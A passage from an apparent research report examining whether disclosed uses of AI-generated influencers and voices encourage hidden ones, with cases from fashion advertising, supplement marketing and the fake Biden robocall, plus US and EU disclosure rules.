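Together the teams found 80, so they missed about 20. Both teams probably tend to miss the same well-made fakes, which would make the estimate too low, but it would still be much better than lists whose search methods changed between May and September.

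That recount would show whether labels declined. To find out whether labelled fakes caused unlabelled ones, researchers could use television markets that cross state borders. Stations in Kansas City, for instance, serve both Kansas and Missouri. If one state starts to require labels and its neighbour doesn't, campaigns near the border in the state without the requirement will see more labelled fakes on local television than campaigns elsewhere in that state, though both groups have the same tools and are subject to the same law.

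If labelled fakes weaken the norm, unlabelled fakes should increase more near the border. If labelled fakes build a better norm, campaigns there should start adding labels that no law requires. If cost and incentives matter instead, the two groups should behave alike. The difference might be small because campaign staff also see ads from other states online. The researchers would therefore need to ask consultants which ads they had watched before making their own.

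## Commercial advertising: from openly artificial influencers to hidden ones

Advertisers used openly artificial people years before political parties did, so any precedent has had longer to influence others. Brands were hiring computer-drawn characters by 2018, while most of the hidden AI personas that journalists have exposed date from 2025 and 2026. Some of the people behind the hidden personas have also explained where they got the idea, sometimes in tutorials for would-be competitors, so it is easier than in politics to find out whether later users knew of the disclosed use. In the two best-documented cases, the idea appears to have come from other hidden personas and sales tutorials, not from the famous open characters.

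### From Lil Miquela to Vogue

Lil Miquela, probably the best-known virtual influencer, first posted on Instagram on 23 April 2016. Her makers animated her by computer and presented her as a 19-year-old singer and model. People were unsure what she was, and there was a rumour that the British model Emily Bador was behind the account. In April 2018 a second character, Bermuda, supposedly hacked the account and deleted Miquela's pictures. Both characters turned out to belong to Brud, a Los Angeles startup. Prada had already used Miquela to promote its Milan Fashion Week show that February, and Calvin Klein and Samsung later hired her too. Even this openly artificial influencer therefore began with some concealment, since brands and fans were following her before they knew who owned her.

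Other characters looked more like photographs of real people. The photographer Cameron-James Wilson created Shudu, often called the first digital supermodel, in April 2017. The agency The Clueless created Aitana López, a fitness enthusiast supposedly from Barcelona, after a review found that human influencers and models kept disrupting its clients' campaigns.

The Guess advertisement in the August 2025 issue of Vogue went a step further, because its model was not a known character. The broadcaster KRDO describes a blonde woman with flushed cheeks and a wide smile, who would not strike a casual reader as unusual. Small print at the top of the page read "Produced by Seraphinne Vallora on AI", according to Aperture's *Fashion Photography’s AI Reckoning*. Seraphinne Vallora is a London marketing agency. The public argument began with a TikTok video about the ad that got more than 2.7 million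 views, so the small print alone evidently did little to inform people.

Critics objected that the images set unrealistic standards of beauty and threatened jobs in fashion, Dezeen reports. 6abc's *Controversy stirs over AI generated 'models' in new Guess ads* quotes a TikTok user who predicted that models and photographers would all be out of work. The agency insisted that it employed human creatives, but it advertised savings on photographers, sets, travel and models on its website, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Models Now Appear in ‘Vogue’ Magazine* (2025). These complaints would apply equally to an unlabelled AI model, so the label seems to have earned Guess little credit.

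A month later, the clothing company J.Crew got into similar trouble over realistic AI images on Instagram. Aperture compares the two cases and says that Guess, at least, "wasn't trying to fool anyone". This is the closest fashion example of a labelled fake followed by a deceptive one, and J.Crew's staff had probably heard about the Vogue ad. But the evidence shows only that J.Crew's images came after the Guess ad, and a month is a short time to plan a campaign. The obvious lesson of the Guess affair was also that an AI label attracts trouble, so if J.Crew learned anything from it, the outrage may have encouraged concealment more than any growing acceptance did.

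### How a known fake can still mislead

A viewer who knows that an influencer is artificial can still form false beliefs about the product. Someone who recommends a face cream implies that they have tried it, but a virtual influencer never has. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes a vice president of the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator, who makes this point about every avatar or virtual persona. An "AI-generated" label doesn't correct the impression that somebody has tested the cream, because viewers may assume that the character is passing on what real customers told the company.

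Pictures can also make claims about what a product does. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the case for disclosure is much stronger when AI images demonstrate a specific benefit, such as removing more stains than a rival product. A label discloses only that the picture is artificial, so the advertiser still needs evidence that the real product removes the stains.

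The character's body can also mislead. A Vogue reader may compare herself with the Guess model even after reading the small print, because she can know that nobody has that body and still see it as a standard to meet. The experiments in which people kept relying on a deepfake they knew to be false make this plausible, but they tested judgements of guilt rather than of one's own appearance.

A virtual influencer can seem to have opinions of her own. Miquela spoke up for social causes, and in a 2019 video she described being sexually assaulted, which the singer Kehlani called ignorant and offensive. Viewers could know that Miquela was a drawing and still forget that a company with products to promote had written her opinions. In 2025 she fronted a campaign for the National Marrow Donor Program, a US charity, with a story about being diagnosed with leukaemia. That story was also fictional, but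 it was based on the experiences of real patients, and the charity did not present it as independent praise.

These examples suggest a more precise version of the erosion view. Openly artificial influencers may have accustomed people to recommendations that aren't based on experience. A hidden persona adds only the false claim that the person exists.

### What disclosure costs an advertiser

The experiments described earlier had conflicting results on whether advertisers lose clicks or trust by admitting that they use AI. None measured the effect of an invented person separately from other uses of AI, such as a generated background. Any loss could be larger for an invented customer, because her recommendation is worthless once viewers know she doesn't exist.

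In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 79 percent of Americans said they had seen ads that looked AI-made in the past 30 days. Forty-nine percent viewed the use of AI in ads negatively, 19 percent positively and 32 percent neutrally. Ads that look AI-made have therefore become a much more common sight, but many people still disapprove of the practice. The survey asked about AI ads in general, not about ads that hide their use of AI.

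In January, Advertiser Perceptions (2026) asked people at agencies and marketing companies when it was most important to disclose the use of AI. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

| When disclosure matters most | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| When law or platform policy requires it | 52% |
| For sensitive topics such as health, finance and politics | 52% |
| When the AI content is not obvious | 41% |
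| When an ad uses AI-generated people or voices | 40% |
| It depends on the client's policies | 25% |
| Every time | 17% |

After nine years of openly virtual influencers, labelling had still not become a general custom. Only two in five respondents chose invented people as a case where disclosure matters most, while more chose cases where the law requires it. This counts against the view that open use teaches the industry to label, though there is no earlier survey to show whether the share was rising or falling.

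### Where the hidden personas come from

Undisclosed AI personas have become common in several industries. The New York Times' *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed* found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans, with many of the ads apparently aimed at older women. Harrison Dupré's *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (2026) reports that apps for tracking weight-loss drugs use these personas to attract customers on TikTok. A Guardian investigation, summarized in PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026), found AI avatars posing as ordinary customers in wedding testimonials and unboxing videos. It also found that some brands made content creators sign agreements not to reveal the practice.

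It is often unclear whether an advertiser knows that the influencers it promotes are fake. Temu, an online marketplace, pays to promote social media posts that link to its products. *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads* (Edwards, 2026) describes research by the Czech non-profit Online Risk Labs, which found that 73 of the 100 creators whose posts Temu promoted most in Britain and the EU are probably fake. The leading one, "Ya Lili", got more than a billion views in 16 months. Temu may have known, or the people running the accounts may have deceived it too.

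Some of this started before the Guess ad in Vogue. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) had studied 125 Facebook pages that each posted at least 50 AI images, some of them run by spammers and scammers. The ad can't have inspired those pages, but Miquela came earlier and could have.

#### Emily Hart

KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* gives the fullest account of how a hidden persona was created. Emily was supposedly a nurse from Buffalo who loved beer, ice fishing and Donald Trump. Her maker, who goes by "Sam", was a 22-year-old medical student in northern India. He had already tried fitness coaching, selling study notes and making AI clips for YouTube, because an ordinary part-time job would have paid about $100 a month. On Instagram, he saw a blonde soldier who posted pictures of herself with Trump. He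 could tell that she was AI-generated, but she had a huge following, "so I wanted to create that", he said.

His description fits Jessica Foster, a fictional soldier whose account had no AI label and had gained more than a million followers in four months when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote about her in March. Sam had therefore imitated another hidden persona. He volunteered the description, which makes it unusually good evidence of imitation. It also supports the causal claim that he might not have tried this scheme without the soldier, though he would probably have tried another.

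It is harder to say whether labelling the soldier as AI would have made a difference. Sam recognized her as AI without a label, and the size of her audience impressed him. A labelled persona with a million followers might have given him the same idea. But fewer viewers might have followed her if they had read a label, and Sam would then have had less success to copy.

Sam also says that Google's Gemini chatbot, which he used to make the pictures, steered him towards conservative men. In IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI*, he recalls that it called them a "cheat code". Google disputes this and says Gemini merely answered a question about reaching a particular political audience. Sam did not believe the anti-immigrant captions he posted every day. He wrote them for business reasons, because divisive posts got more attention.

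The case involves both disclosed and undisclosed use. Emily's Instagram account had no label, but Sam says he told paying subscribers that she was artificial, and that most did not seem to care. Two or three wrote that they had guessed and would support her anyway because she supported Trump. When he tried a liberal persona with dyed red hair and a nose ring, people called it AI slop and ignored it. Sam felt guilty about deceiving people, so he may exaggerate how open he was. If his account is accurate, disclosing that a persona is artificial barely reduces its support among some audiences but eliminates nearly all of it among others.

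Sam sold Emily's explicit pictures on Fanvue, a subscription site that allows AI personas, because its larger competitor OnlyFans bans fully synthetic ones. Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* found that all but one of half a dozen AI influencers who had posted fake pictures with celebrities also had Fanvue profiles. A business that accepts open AI personas thus gives hidden ones a way to get paid, whether or not it makes hiding more acceptable. Bans don't always keep such personas out, however. Indicator's *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* found that Jessica Foster had an OnlyFans account, which OnlyFans said belonged to a creator whose identity it had verified.

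#### Rosabella

Methods for making AI ads can spread through teaching. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes a February 2026 YouTube video in which the New Zealand content creator Harry Chang explained how he had made a TikTok ad for the supplement brand Rosabella. He copied the script from another seller's account and changed it to suggest a traditional remedy from Africa or Asia. He generated one woman with Google's Veo 3 and another with HeyGen, and gave the second a voice from ElevenLabs, the company that built Jennifer Wexton's voice clone. The ad got 1.3 million views. Chang advised viewers to match the avatar's age to the customer's, because older people trust speakers who look like them.

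Humann, a competitor, has sued Ambrosia Brands, Rosabella's parent company, alleging that the company coached creators in a private chat channel and that nearly all the "doctors" in the videos were AI-generated. Ambrosia replies that the complaint contains no facts showing that it induced others to make the videos. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products.

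Chang hid the AI from customers but was open about it with other sellers, who are likely to copy him. In the title of one video, he promises $51,000 a month from AI influencers and adds "(feels illegal)". He evidently knew that many people would disapprove, but he advertised the method anyway. The brand's background owes little to Miquela. Mallory DeMille, who investigated the brand for a podcast, says the people behind it came from dropshipping, in which online sellers take orders for goods they never stock, and that the AI characters reuse stories that had worked for human wellness influencers.

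In both cases, the open use came first, but there is no sign that it inspired the hidden one. The methods overlap only partly, since Miquela's makers animated a single celebrity by hand over many years, while Rosabella's creators could invent a new doctor for every video. Both honest and dishonest advertisers use the tools of 2025 and 2026, as we would expect if cheaper tools caused both the open and hidden uses.

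#### What the makers say about norms

The marketing of Modern Antidote, a supplement sold by Josemaria Silvestrini, is an intermediate case. Silvestrini relies on more than three dozen independent creators, and one of their personas is Melanskia, an Amish woman with over 300,000 Instagram followers. Her account does not disclose that she is AI-generated, but Silvestrini discussed her openly in a New York Times article that The Star ran as *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026). He stresses cost and speed, and says AI saved him tens of thousands of dollars on his logo, packaging and website. Asked about customers who object to the avatars, he said the company was thinking about how to evolve "as norms develop around this".

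That remark gives some support to both views about norms. If Silvestrini means it, he regards the norm as unsettled, so the behaviour of respected brands could still influence him in either direction. But he was speaking to a reporter and did not name any brand whose example he was following. Wilson, Shudu's creator, now runs The Diigitals, an agency for virtual models. He told the Times that most of the ways early adopters have found to make money with AI seem deceptive. He has a commercial reason to distance himself from them, and supporters of open labelling would say that this kind of distancing is how a better norm develops. So far his disapproval does not seem to have had any consequences for the hidden sellers.

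### Two disclosures in 3,379 files

The broadest count of undisclosed AI in advertising comes from Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media. In September 2026, it searched Meta's public ad archive for the names of 509 companies and ran 37,768 images and videos through its own detector. The detector flagged 3,379 (8.9 percent) as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of these mentioned AI in the text of the ad (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*).

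Resemble profits if people believe that undisclosed AI is everywhere, and its detector can be wrong. Suppose it catches every AI file but also flags 2 percent of the genuine ones. The true number of AI files, *n*, would then satisfy

*n* + 0.02 × (37,768 − *n*) = 3,379,

which gives about 2,680. Roughly 700 of the flags, or one in five, would be false. Even so, two disclosures among 2,680 files would still be almost none, so false flags matter much more for the claim that AI is common than for the claim that advertisers rarely mention it.

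The way Resemble counted disclosures is a bigger problem. It looked for mentions of AI only in the accompanying text, so it would have missed a notice inside the picture, like the one on the Guess ad. Some uses of AI also don't call for a notice. Only 46 percent of the fakes showed a person, and some of the rest were designed layouts or images too stylized to fool anyone. The search also picked up ads by retailers, unrelated pages and scammers who used a brand's name to lure victims. Resemble could not tell where most of the ads had run, so it is impossible to say how many broke a disclosure law.

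The count is good evidence that advertisers on Facebook and Instagram seldom mention AI in their text. It covers only one month, so it can't show whether disclosure has become rarer since the first openly virtual influencers appeared, or why. Seventy percent of the fakes were realistic enough to pass for photographs or real footage, which suggests that the early Miquela's openly artificial look is now unusual.

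### The rules for artificial endorsers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising whether a human or a virtual character delivers the message. When the endorser is virtual, this power applies to what the ad leads people to believe, for example that someone used a supplement and felt better. There is still no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to the law firm Manatt's guide *New York Synthetic Performer Law*, and states have begun to fill the gap.

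Since 9 June 2026, New York's law on synthetic performers has required advertisers to disclose AI-generated people in their ads. Protzmann (2026), in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, explains that a synthetic performer is a digitally created human character who is not recognizable as a real person, while a digital replica imitates someone who exists. Melanskia would be a synthetic performer, and a fake endorsement by a film star would use a digital replica.

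New York's governor signed the law in December 2025, four months after the Guess ad. The controversy over the ad may have prompted legislators to act, since the law addresses both groups that critics worried about, consumers and creative workers. But hidden AI personas were also spreading by then and could also have prompted the law. One hidden seller, Silvestrini, told the Times in March that his lawyers were working to make his brand comply by June. No one in these cases has reported as concrete a response to another brand's good example.

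The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied to advertising since 2 August 2026. Like New York's law, they mostly bind whoever makes or deploys the ad, not the platform that carries it. A code of practice adds more detailed commitments, such as using specific labels for AI-generated content, and Meta says it will sign, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI disclosure pact will reel in AI slop*. Older consumer law may also cover many hidden personas. Stuart Lester, a London advertising lawyer, told Edwards that presenting fake accounts as real individuals would certainly be misleading in Britain and probably in the EU.

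Resemble collected its ads one month after the EU duties began and three months after New York's. If many of the photorealistic people in them did need a label, the new rules had not yet changed much. Platforms may change more by labeling ads themselves instead of leaving the decision to advertisers. *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google began using its SynthID watermark to detect AI content in ads and label it automatically. Other advertisers can't tell from an automatic label whether the ad's maker wanted to be honest.

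### Telling imitation from cheaper tools

An experiment could separate the effects of better tools and more examples, which tend to arrive together. Researchers could hire several hundred freelance ad makers to promote a vitamin and pay them according to sales in a simulated shop. Half would get a cheap AI video tool and half an expensive one. Before starting, half of each group would watch a successful ad with a clearly labelled AI person, and the rest would watch the same ad with a human actor. The researchers would count how many in each group submitted an ad in which an AI person poses as a real customer. The table uses invented figures to show what each view predicts.

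| Tool | Example watched first | Cost drives misuse | Open use weakens the norm | Open use builds a better norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Human actor | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expensive | Labelled AI person | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Cheap | Human actor | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Cheap | Labelled AI person | 30% | 45% | 15% |

Price could matter under all three views, so a useful test would compare people who had the same tool but watched different examples. Another group should watch an unlabelled AI persona and learn how much money it made, which is close to what Sam and Chang's students saw. If that example increased hidden use and the labelled one did not, the people making hidden personas would be imitating successful deception, and persuading Guess or Prada to give up labelled models would do little to stop them.

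Researchers could test outside the laboratory whether openly artificial influencers encourage hidden ones, using the public ad archives that EU law requires large platforms to keep. They could count unlabelled AI people each month in ads for fashion, where the famous openly artificial influencers worked, and for supplements, where such influencers are much less prominent. A better video generator should increase hidden personas in both industries at about the same time, whereas a celebrated open campaign that set a precedent should increase them first in fashion. The exposed cases are concentrated in supplements and adult subscriptions, which favours cost and incentives as the explanation, but journalists may have looked hardest where a fake doctor or girlfriend could do the most harm.

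## AI voices in automated calls: announced uses and fraudulent ones

A phone call has no image to label, so a caller who uses an AI voice has to disclose it aloud, preferably early in the call. Some callers have disclosed it only to people other than those they called. For example, a mayor who tells a press conference about his cloned voice informs reporters and their readers, but not the residents who answered his calls the week before.

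Automated calls are also a good place to look for precedent, because Steve Kramer, who ordered the fake Biden call, the best-known fraudulent one, left an unusually full record of texts, emails, interviews and court testimony. One text shows that he was already asking for a cloned voice before Eric Adams told reporters about his own.

### Telling the public and telling the listener

In May 2018, *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) announced a Google system that carries out tasks by telephone. At the company's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex talking to people at a hair salon and a restaurant. The audience knew they were hearing a machine, but the people who answered the phone apparently did not. Duplex even said "ummm" and "aaah". The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called this "horrifying", and within days Google promised a product with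 disclosure built in (Fortune, 2018).

Google did not explain how the disclosure would work, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*. Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls* quotes The Verge's description of a call recorded when a few owners of Google's Pixel phones began using Duplex. Duplex said that it was calling from Google to make a reservation for a client and that the call might be recorded, but it never said that it was an automated system. Public criticism had quickly led Google to promise disclosure, as supporters of labelling would expect, but at first the promise did little for the person answering the phone.

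Adams's calls also did not mention AI. He told reporters about them on the same day he launched a plan for responsible AI in city government, which the city announced in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). Governing's *The mayor is making deepfakes of himself* takes its title from a remark by Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group that monitors surveillance technology. Adams responded to the general complaint by saying that he had to speak to people in languages they understood.

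The number of calls varied widely by language. Calma (2023) cites a count by the news site The City of thousands of calls in Spanish, over 250 in Yiddish, over 160 in Mandarin, 89 in Cantonese and 23 in Haitian Creole. Few people can therefore have heard the mayor's voice in Mandarin, but those who did were given no explanation.

The startup Civox built "Ashley", an AI caller introduced in December 2023, for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. Unlike an ordinary automated call, Ashley held a conversation, and none of its answers were recorded in advance (Tong and Coster, 2023, *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller*). It began by giving its name and saying that it was "an artificial intelligence volunteer". Civox also gave it a slightly metallic voice to remind people that they were talking to an AI. No law required either measure,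 according to a copy of the Reuters article reposted by ACHE.

The metallic voice is a good way to disclose AI use by telephone, because someone who misses the first sentence, or a relative who is handed the phone later, can still hear that the voice is artificial. Google had done the opposite by adding hesitations that made Duplex sound more human.

Daniels wanted Ashley to set a precedent, and told PoliticsPA that the calls could show AI being effective as well as ethical and transparent, and that she was happy to "lead by example". Ashley had completed more than 1,000 calls to likely Democratic primary voters by the time Daniels announced the project. Experts quoted by iNFOnews worried about data security and voters' trust.

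| Date | Call | Voice | Were the people called told it was AI? | Who else was told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Duplex demonstration | Invented | Apparently not | The conference audience |
| By October 2023 | Adams | His own, cloned | No | Reporters, afterwards |
| December 2023 | Ashley | Invented and metallic | Yes, in the opening words | Reporters |
| January 2024 | Fake Biden call | Biden's, cloned without consent | No | Nobody, until its maker came forward |

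If disclosure has to reach the person who answers the call, only Ashley's calls fully count as disclosed use. Adams's calls were closer to the documentary *Roadrunner*, whose viewers learned of the cloned voice from interviews with its director.

### How Kramer arranged the Biden call

Kramer was a consultant who had worked for decades on mostly Democratic campaigns. Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination, had recently paid him about $260,000, mainly to collect signatures to get on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. Phillips's campaign condemned the call and denied knowing about it, and Kramer has always said he acted alone.

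According to the FCC, Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to get people's attention. On Saturday 20 January he sent the script to Paul Carpenter, the New Orleans magician, who returned two versions of the recording the same day. Kramer gave the broadcasting firm a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to start calling at 6.15 on Sunday evening, playing the message to anyone who picked up and leaving it on answering machines.

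He also gave the calls a false caller ID, the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a local number. Strangers began phoning Sullivan two minutes after the calls' start time. She left dinner at a restaurant to deal with them and spent the next day correcting what voters had heard.

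Kramer says he wanted to alert the country. In *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024), he says he had grown more worried since the 2022 midterms that campaigns would use AI harmfully, and made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. In NBC News' *Democratic operative admits to commissioning fake Biden robocall that used AI* (2024), he compared himself to the revolutionary heroes Paul Revere and Thomas Paine, and boasted that $500 had bought him about $5 million worth of media attention and regulatory action.

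Kramer's behaviour at the time is hard to reconcile with his claim that the call was a warning. When the first news report appeared, he sent Carpenter a link to it with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter says Kramer also told him that nobody could trace the call and asked him to delete their emails. Kramer said nothing in public for a month, until Carpenter went to the press. He explained that he had been waiting for the South Carolina primary to finish and that speaking earlier would have spoiled the effect. Sullivan told CyberScoop that she thinks he invented the warning to "cover his tracks" (*Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won’t ‘get anywhere’*, 2024).

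If Kramer was telling the truth about his motive, he relied on the norm against faking a president's voice, because he would not have gotten $5 million worth of attention if the public no longer minded. If he was lying, he may have wanted to keep Biden's voters at home. In either case, he need not have thought that announced uses had made the technique acceptable.

### Where the idea came from

Kramer texted Carpenter "Have AI voice project" on 27 September 2023, according to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). The project was a clone of the voice of Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, for an automated poll on the presidential primary. Adams did not tell reporters about his calls until 16 October, and Ashley launched in December. Adams's announcement therefore can't have introduced Kramer to voice cloning.

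Adams might still have influenced Kramer in a narrow way. Kramer used to live in New York and had worked in its city politics, so he could have heard about the mayor's calls privately or known someone who received one. According to *NYC Mayor Uses Voice Tech for Multilingual Robocalls* (Klie, 2023), the mayor's office also used ElevenLabs. Or the mild reaction to the mayor's announcement might have encouraged Kramer to go from a poll to something worse. But he has given many interviews about his reasons, and the ones quoted here don't mention Adams.

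The Graham calls probably taught Kramer more. They went to 300 likely Republican voters, and he told NBC News that four times as many people responded as would have to an ordinary automated call. If 2 percent of people respond to an ordinary call, four times that would be 8 percent, or 24 of the 300, which is too few to measure the advantage precisely. The figure also comes from Kramer himself, who is good at attracting publicity. But if he believed it, he would have concluded from his own trial that a familiar voice gets more people to respond.

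That trial also shows that when a campaign announces a cloned voice at the start of a call, it may lose some of the people who would have stayed on the line for a senator. Ashley's metallic voice carries the same risk. A poll could measure this loss directly by comparing an announced clone with a hidden one, provided the politician had agreed to both.

Kramer says he got the idea because clients had begun asking him about AI work. Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that he spoke at his trial of frequent calls from people using AI in campaigns. Sullivan says he told her that other campaigns had asked him to do "bad things", which she took to mean deceptive calls like the one that used her number. These claims come from an interested party, but they suggest a descriptive norm that formed in private. Kramer thought many people in his business were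 already using AI or about to, and he learned this from potential customers rather than from a mayor or candidate who had announced using it.

| Precedent question | Duplex | Adams | Ashley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it come before the Biden call? | Yes | Yes, but Kramer had already ordered a clone | Yes, but Kramer had already ordered a clone |
| Did Kramer know of it? | Unknown | Unknown, though his New York work makes it plausible | Unknown |
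| Was the method the same? | No | Partly: a cloned voice, but the mayor's own | No |
| Would he have acted anyway? | Probably | Very probably | Very probably |

The record does show one way that legitimate use helped the fraud. Carpenter says he assumed that Kramer worked for the politicians whose voices he was copying and that their campaigns had approved. According to CJME, Carpenter said that Kramer pitched the job as a possible way to save time and money. A candidate could sensibly clone his own voice for that reason, so the request did not sound fraudulent.

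Carpenter said that he had mistaken an impersonation for an authorized clone, not that he had come to think impersonation was fine. He had good reason to present himself as innocent while investigators were looking at the call, but his account is believable. Such a mistake is easier to make if campaigns are known to commission authorized clones. More announced use could therefore help dishonest customers deceive the people and companies who make voices for them, even if everyone's disapproval of fraud stayed just as strong.

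### Fraudsters who leave no record

Kramer is unusual because investigators found him and he talks freely. Learning where the idea came from is usually much harder with ordinary voice fraud.

The fraud against a British energy firm in March 2019 came ten months after Google demonstrated Duplex, so Duplex preceded at least some of the early crimes with cloned voices. But the two cases have little in common, and there is little evidence that the thief even imitated Duplex. Duplex held a conversation by itself in an invented voice, whereas the thief needed to sound like one particular executive. The demonstration may have made people think about what computers could do on the telephone, as many other products did.

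Even large totals of reported fraud would not show whether announced uses of AI voices make fraudulent ones more acceptable, because they don't show whether the thieves had seen any announced uses. A mother who hears her son begging for money often can't tell afterwards whether the voice came from software or a good mimic. Reports also rise when newspapers warn about cloning, because more victims think of it as an explanation.

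Candidates who sent authorized clones of their own voices to very large numbers of voters would offer a better test than the case of one mayor. Researchers could compare reports of voice fraud in districts that received such calls with reports in similar districts that did not, using the same definition of fraud in both. A larger rise in the districts with the calls would be some evidence of an effect. But the calls might have increased fraud without making it seem more acceptable, since people used to hearing politicians on the phone could be easier to fool.

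### Why consent is a different test

The Biden call led the FCC to speed up its plans for AI calls, NBC News reports. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the call, the FCC ruled that AI-generated human voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Unless an exemption applies, callers who use these voices therefore need the recipient's consent in advance, and for telemarketing they need it in writing. Inside Global Tech (2024) adds that the restriction applies even if a live agent controls the voice to make it seem that somebody else is speaking.

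The FCC's headline said it had made AI voices in automated calls illegal. That was an overstatement, as JD Supra points out, because the ruling still allows callers who comply with the Act to use AI voices.

Consent lets people decide whether a machine may call them, while disclosure lets them know what they are listening to. If a voter agrees to automated calls from a campaign, the campaign could satisfy the consent requirement and still use an AI voice that she takes for a human volunteer. If a different campaign calls her without permission, the call may be unlawful even if it begins with a clear statement that the voice is AI.

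The ruling does not address a second kind of consent, that of the person whose voice is used. Adams consented to the use of his own voice, but he could not consent on behalf of the residents he called.

The ruling probably mattered more for a caller like Ashley than for one like Kramer. Kramer's message was a recording, so the Act already covered it as a "prerecorded" voice. Ashley generated answers during the call, and the ruling removed any doubt that such a voice needs consent. The most open of the four callers was therefore the kind most affected, and Ashley's polite introduction would not have replaced consent.

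The consent and identification requirements for calls that use artificial voices could also apply to people with disabilities, such as someone who can't speak clearly and phones a stranger using a voice clone like Jennifer Wexton's. The FCC evidently saw this risk, since it later proposed exempting such callers from those requirements so that they need not fear liability.

The consent rule is less likely to inconvenience fraudsters. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, a think tank, told Fortune (2024) that the worst offenders know they are breaking the law and disregard it. Following the rule also doesn't teach anyone to announce an AI voice, so the rule alone can't build the norm that Daniels hoped to encourage.

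### A spoken notice that is still only proposed

In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules that would also require disclosure. Callers using an AI-generated voice would have to say so clearly at the beginning of each call, and businesses asking for consent to automated calls would have to explain that some calls might use AI. Callers who use artificial or recorded voices must already identify themselves at the start, but they need not mention the technology (Federal Register, 2024).

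The FCC also asked whether a special tone or an icon should mark AI calls. A tone would work for people who don't understand the language of the call, as some of Adams's listeners did not, but only if they had learned what it meant. An icon could appear before anyone answered. Either might let millions of people hear AI calls that were disclosed as such, which made the proposal the closest thing to a national trial of the view that open use builds a better norm.

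The trial has not begun. The FCC was still working on the rules when Donald Trump won the election in November 2024, and by December 2025 it appeared to favor looser regulation, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In October 2025, the commissioners had unanimously approved a separate proposal to simplify or drop several rules on automated calls. According to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*, one change under consideration concerns the phone number that a prerecorded message must give. The FCC therefore seems unlikely to require a spoken notice about AI soon.

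### Large penalties, mostly unpaid

None of the penalties against Kramer depended on his use of AI. The FCC fined him for sending false caller ID information with intent to defraud and cause harm. It checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious:

3,000 × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000.

The agency did not accuse him of breaking the consent law, as Inside Global Tech (2024) notes. That claim came in a lawsuit by the League of Women Voters and three people who had received the call. All three people had realized that the voice was not Biden's, and they voted. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) dealt with four claims, and announcing that the voice was AI would not have defeated all of them.

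| Law | What it asks | Would announcing the AI have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting Rights Act | Did the call try to intimidate or coerce voters? | Not necessarily |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Had the recipient agreed to an artificial or recorded voice? | No |
| New Hampshire law on recorded political messages | Did the message say who sent it and who paid? | No |
| New Hampshire law on the origin of calls | Did the caller knowingly misrepresent where the call came from? | No, because the caller ID was also false |

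Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the factual allegations as conceded, without a trial. It awarded each voter $500 under the federal consent law and $2,000 under the state laws, then tripled the total to $7,500 because he had acted knowingly. According to the League of Women Voters, the final judgment also bars him from making similar deceptive calls nationwide.

In the criminal case, however, a jury acquitted him in June 2025 of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had argued that the suppression law did not apply because the Democratic Party had refused to recognize the primary, making it only a straw poll. The verdict doesn't show whether jurors accepted this argument, believed that he meant to warn people, or had some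 other doubt.

By December 2025, Kramer had refused to pay either the fine or the damages. Another consultant could learn from his case that faking a president's voice can lead to prosecution and the risk of decades in prison, or that someone can admit to it and avoid both prison and payment. The second lesson might weaken the norm against deceptive use more than anything Adams or Daniels did, because it concerns whether deception itself is punished.

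Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, was less able to refuse. It settled with the FCC for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly and authenticate caller ID more strictly. Those checks could stop a spoofed call whether the voice was AI-generated or a human impression, and regardless of what the person who ordered it thought other campaigns were doing.

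## What follows for the usage policies of AI developers

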